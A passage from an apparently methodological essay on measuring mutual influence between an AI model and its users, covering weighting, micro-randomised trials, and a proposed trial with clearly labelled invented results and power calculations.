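For the never-exposed, the weights work as follows. Of the 6,300 people who skipped the first exposure and had the risk factor, only 630 also skipped the second, so each of them counts ten times. Of the 4,200 without the risk factor, 3,360 skipped the second exposure, and each counts 1.25 times. The risks in these two groups are 90% and 30%, so the weighted risk is

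(6,300 × .9 + 4,200 × .3) / 10,500 = 66%.

Researchers also use such weights when two variables may affect each other. For example, *The impact of school absence on mental health* multiplied the weights across survey waves to study absence and mental health in English children.

Weighting works only if the analyst has recorded every common cause of the treatment and the outcome. This is easier with chats, because a complete log of the assistant's input contains everything that could have shaped the reply, apart from chance. But hardly any two long histories are alike, so the analyst has to summarise them, and the summary may leave out whatever the assistant reacted to. Kireyev, who also used weighting, avoided much of this problem by studying only the first reply.

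Weights can also correct for dropout. In the example of 100 users, giving double weight to each of the 25 unmoved users who stayed brings the average change back to .5. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of weighting for people who returned for a follow-up survey. The correction fails if the people who left differed in ways that the data don't show.

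### Randomising every reply

An evaluator who chooses the replies at random knows the probability of each one and doesn't have to estimate it. *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) proposes a design of this kind for health apps. Each participant may be randomised hundreds or thousands of times.

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes one such trial, HeartSteps, which lasted 42 days and tested phone messages that encourage inactive people to move. Five times a day, the app suggested a walk with probability .3, suggested a brief movement with probability .3, or sent nothing. The researchers counted each person's steps over the next 30 minutes. Because the app chose at random, a participant's mood or the weather could not explain an average difference in steps.

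The closest precedent with a language model is *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-five psychotherapy students practised on simulated patients, and after each session the software randomly chose one of four review activities. Although the median number of randomisations per student was only seven, AI feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks raised ratings of usefulness by 1.29 points out of 7 (95% confidence interval .29 to 2.29). But students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions. They also used strong questions less in the session after the activity they rated highest, which is a good reason to measure both what people report and what they do.

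Louie and colleagues randomised after each conversation. Fresh and Shin suggest randomising messages within a conversation, which would stop the user's reactions from determining which version of a reply comes next.

### A proposed evaluation

The protocol below is a proposal, and its results are invented. It measures how sure people feel about a harmless everyday choice, such as which musical instrument to learn. The evaluator recruits 200 adults for three weekly sessions, each with ten assistant replies.

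For every reply, the assistant drafts a recommendation, and the software turns it into two versions of similar length. The direct version gives the recommendation and the reasons for it, and the tentative version gives the same content plus the main uncertainty. The software then picks one at random, with equal probability, to show the user. Both versions come from one draft because, as Fresh and Shin warn, messages that differ in one feature usually differ in others.

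The evaluator scores the certainty of every user and assistant message from 0 to 10, and uses a random sample of human labels to correct for labelling errors. Users also rate their own certainty at the start and end of each session. The evaluator then fits the two actor-partner equations for alternating turns.

To estimate *p* in the user's equation, the evaluator uses only the variation in the assistant's certainty that came from the coin toss. If direct replies score 2 points higher than tentative ones, and the user's next message scores 0.2 points higher after a direct reply, *p* is 0.2/2 = 0.1. Adjusting for the message the user wrote just before the reply is safe, since the reply can't have affected it. The calculation assumes that the two versions affect users only through their certainty. If the tentative version also seems more honest, *p* will include the effect of that perceived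 honesty.

The evaluator estimates the assistant's equation by branching each user's chat at one point into four copies of the history. One copy is unchanged, one has the user's latest message rewritten to be 1 point more certain, one has the assistant's previous reply rewritten in the same way, and one has both rewritten. The assistant, under its ordinary instructions, then writes ten replies to each copy, or 8,000 in all. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used a similar method and found that rewriting one participant's message, with everything else fixed, shifted the assistant's next response in the predicted direction in four models.

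Nothing in this design randomises the user's own earlier messages, so the evaluator has to estimate the user's self-influence from the log.

### How small an effect the trial can detect

Suppose each user sees 15 replies of each style, a user's scores vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 1, and the true effect varies between users with a standard deviation of .3. The standard error of the average effect is then

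√[(.3² + 1²/15 + 1²/15) / 200] = .033.

The smallest effect the trial would detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors, or .09 points. With direct replies 2 points more certain, this effect corresponds to a *p* of about .05.

| Users | Replies per style | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | .049 | .14 |
| 200 | 15 | .033 | .09 |
| 200 | 30 | .028 | .08 |
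| 400 | 15 | .024 | .07 |

Doubling the number of users helps more than doubling the number of replies, because extra replies don't reduce the variation between users. Detecting small effects takes a large sample in any design of this kind. In *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, lowering the target effect from .2 to .15 raised the required sample from 30 people to 51. Finding out which users respond more strongly takes an even larger sample. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* estimates that such questions typically need two to four times the sample.

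The calculation assumes that all 200 users finish. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion by voice, lost 29% of the 870 people who passed its first attention check. At that rate, the evaluator would need to recruit about 283 users for 200 to finish. Most of the people lost from that study had never spoken to the AI, so its replies can't have put them off. In the proposed trial, the evaluator should record whether the user writes again after each reply, and also compare how often this happens under the two styles. Equal dropout would be reassuring but not conclusive, since one style could drive away sceptics and the other enthusiasts.

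If the trial finds no significant effect, the evaluator should report the .09 alongside that result. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on whether chatbots shift people's values, takes this approach and does not treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

### Carry-over and the choice of model

Earlier replies may still be affecting a user when the next one arrives. Because the coin tosses are independent, the earlier styles balance out on average and don't bias the comparison. However, the .2-point difference is the effect of one direct reply in a conversation that mixes both styles. An assistant that is always direct could have a much larger effect. If the user's self-influence is .8 and *p* is .1, a constant 2-point difference would eventually make the user .1 × 2 / (1 − .8) = 1 point more certain.

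The trial can't observe this, since the chance of thirty direct replies in a row is about one in a billion. A marginal structural model could extrapolate to that case, but only by assuming how the effects of successive replies combine. Qian and colleagues describe a better solution from BariFit, a trial of support after weight-loss surgery. BariFit randomised some features repeatedly and others only once, at the start, to answer questions about a strategy for the whole study. Here, the evaluator could give another 200 users a single style throughout, 100 users per style. If final ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1 after adjusting for first ratings, this comparison would detect a difference of about 0.4 points.

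The standard error of .033 also applies only to the model tested. If the true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of .1, the same result has a standard error of about .105 as an estimate of the average effect across models.

### Reporting all four paths

The invented results might look like this, if the branched replies vary as much as the users' messages do.

| Path | Estimate (95% interval) | Evidence |
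|---|---|---|
| Assistant to user (*p*) | .10 (.07 to .13) | Randomised replies |
| User to assistant (*q*) | .30 (.24 to .36) | Branched histories |
| Assistant to assistant (*b*) | .80 (.74 to .86) | Branched histories |
| User to user (*a*) | .80 (.78 to .82) | Chat log, not randomised |

The estimate of *a* is the least trustworthy, even though it has the narrowest interval. The interval is narrow because the log contains 6,000 replies, so chance adds little error. But it doesn't allow for a lasting mood, which could inflate *a*, as in the delusion logs.

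These estimates match the earlier example in which disturbances fade. But they are uncertain, and if their errors are independent, there is about a one-in-eight chance that *p* × *q* exceeds the threshold for growth.

The same trial can test methods that rely on logs alone. Replies in the same style still vary in certainty, partly in response to the user. An analyst could ignore the random assignment and estimate *p* from that variation, using random intercepts or weights. If this estimate is .25 and the randomised estimate is .10, the log method overestimates influence in these chats. A close match would give some reason to trust the method on subjects where randomisation is impossible, though its errors could differ there.

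### Memory between sessions

The second session takes place a week after the first, to test whether any change lasts. Users rate their certainty before the assistant writes anything, so this rating reflects only what they have kept from the first session. If the assistant remembers earlier chats, it may then revive a view that the user had begun to drop.

Fresh and Shin warn that memory and model updates can change an assistant during a study, so the evaluator should use a single version of the model and switch memory on for a random half of the users. With 100 users in each half, the trial could reliably detect a difference in a reply's effect between the halves only if it were at least about .19 points. Memory's effect on the assistant's replies is easier to study, because the evaluator can generate replies to the same history with and without the stored memories.

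*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) shows that longer studies of chatbots with memory are feasible. It combined donated transcripts from companion apps with a study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions.

### Which replies can be randomised

An evaluator should randomise only between replies that independent reviewers consider at least as safe as the one the user would otherwise have received. This rules out some informative experiments. Kireyev notes that a randomised test of refusals would mean deliberately answering risky requests, which is partly why he used chat logs instead.

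The rule also has to apply from moment to moment. HeartSteps never sent a suggestion when a participant's phone indicated that they might be driving. In the proposed trial, the software would stop randomising and send the usual reply if a user seemed distressed, or if the conversation turned from choosing an instrument to quitting a job to play it. The results would therefore not cover those moments. Before users agree to take part, they should know that the assistant's manner will vary. They should also be able to stop at any time without losing their payment.

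No trial under this rule could have an assistant endorse a delusion. But clinicians might consider two protective replies equally acceptable, such as asking what else could explain the user's suspicion and suggesting that the user talk it over with someone they trust. Randomising between those replies would test part of the dispute over AI psychosis, because a difference in users' later beliefs would show that the assistant's words had some effect. Finding no difference would provide little evidence about endorsement, since neither group would have received any.
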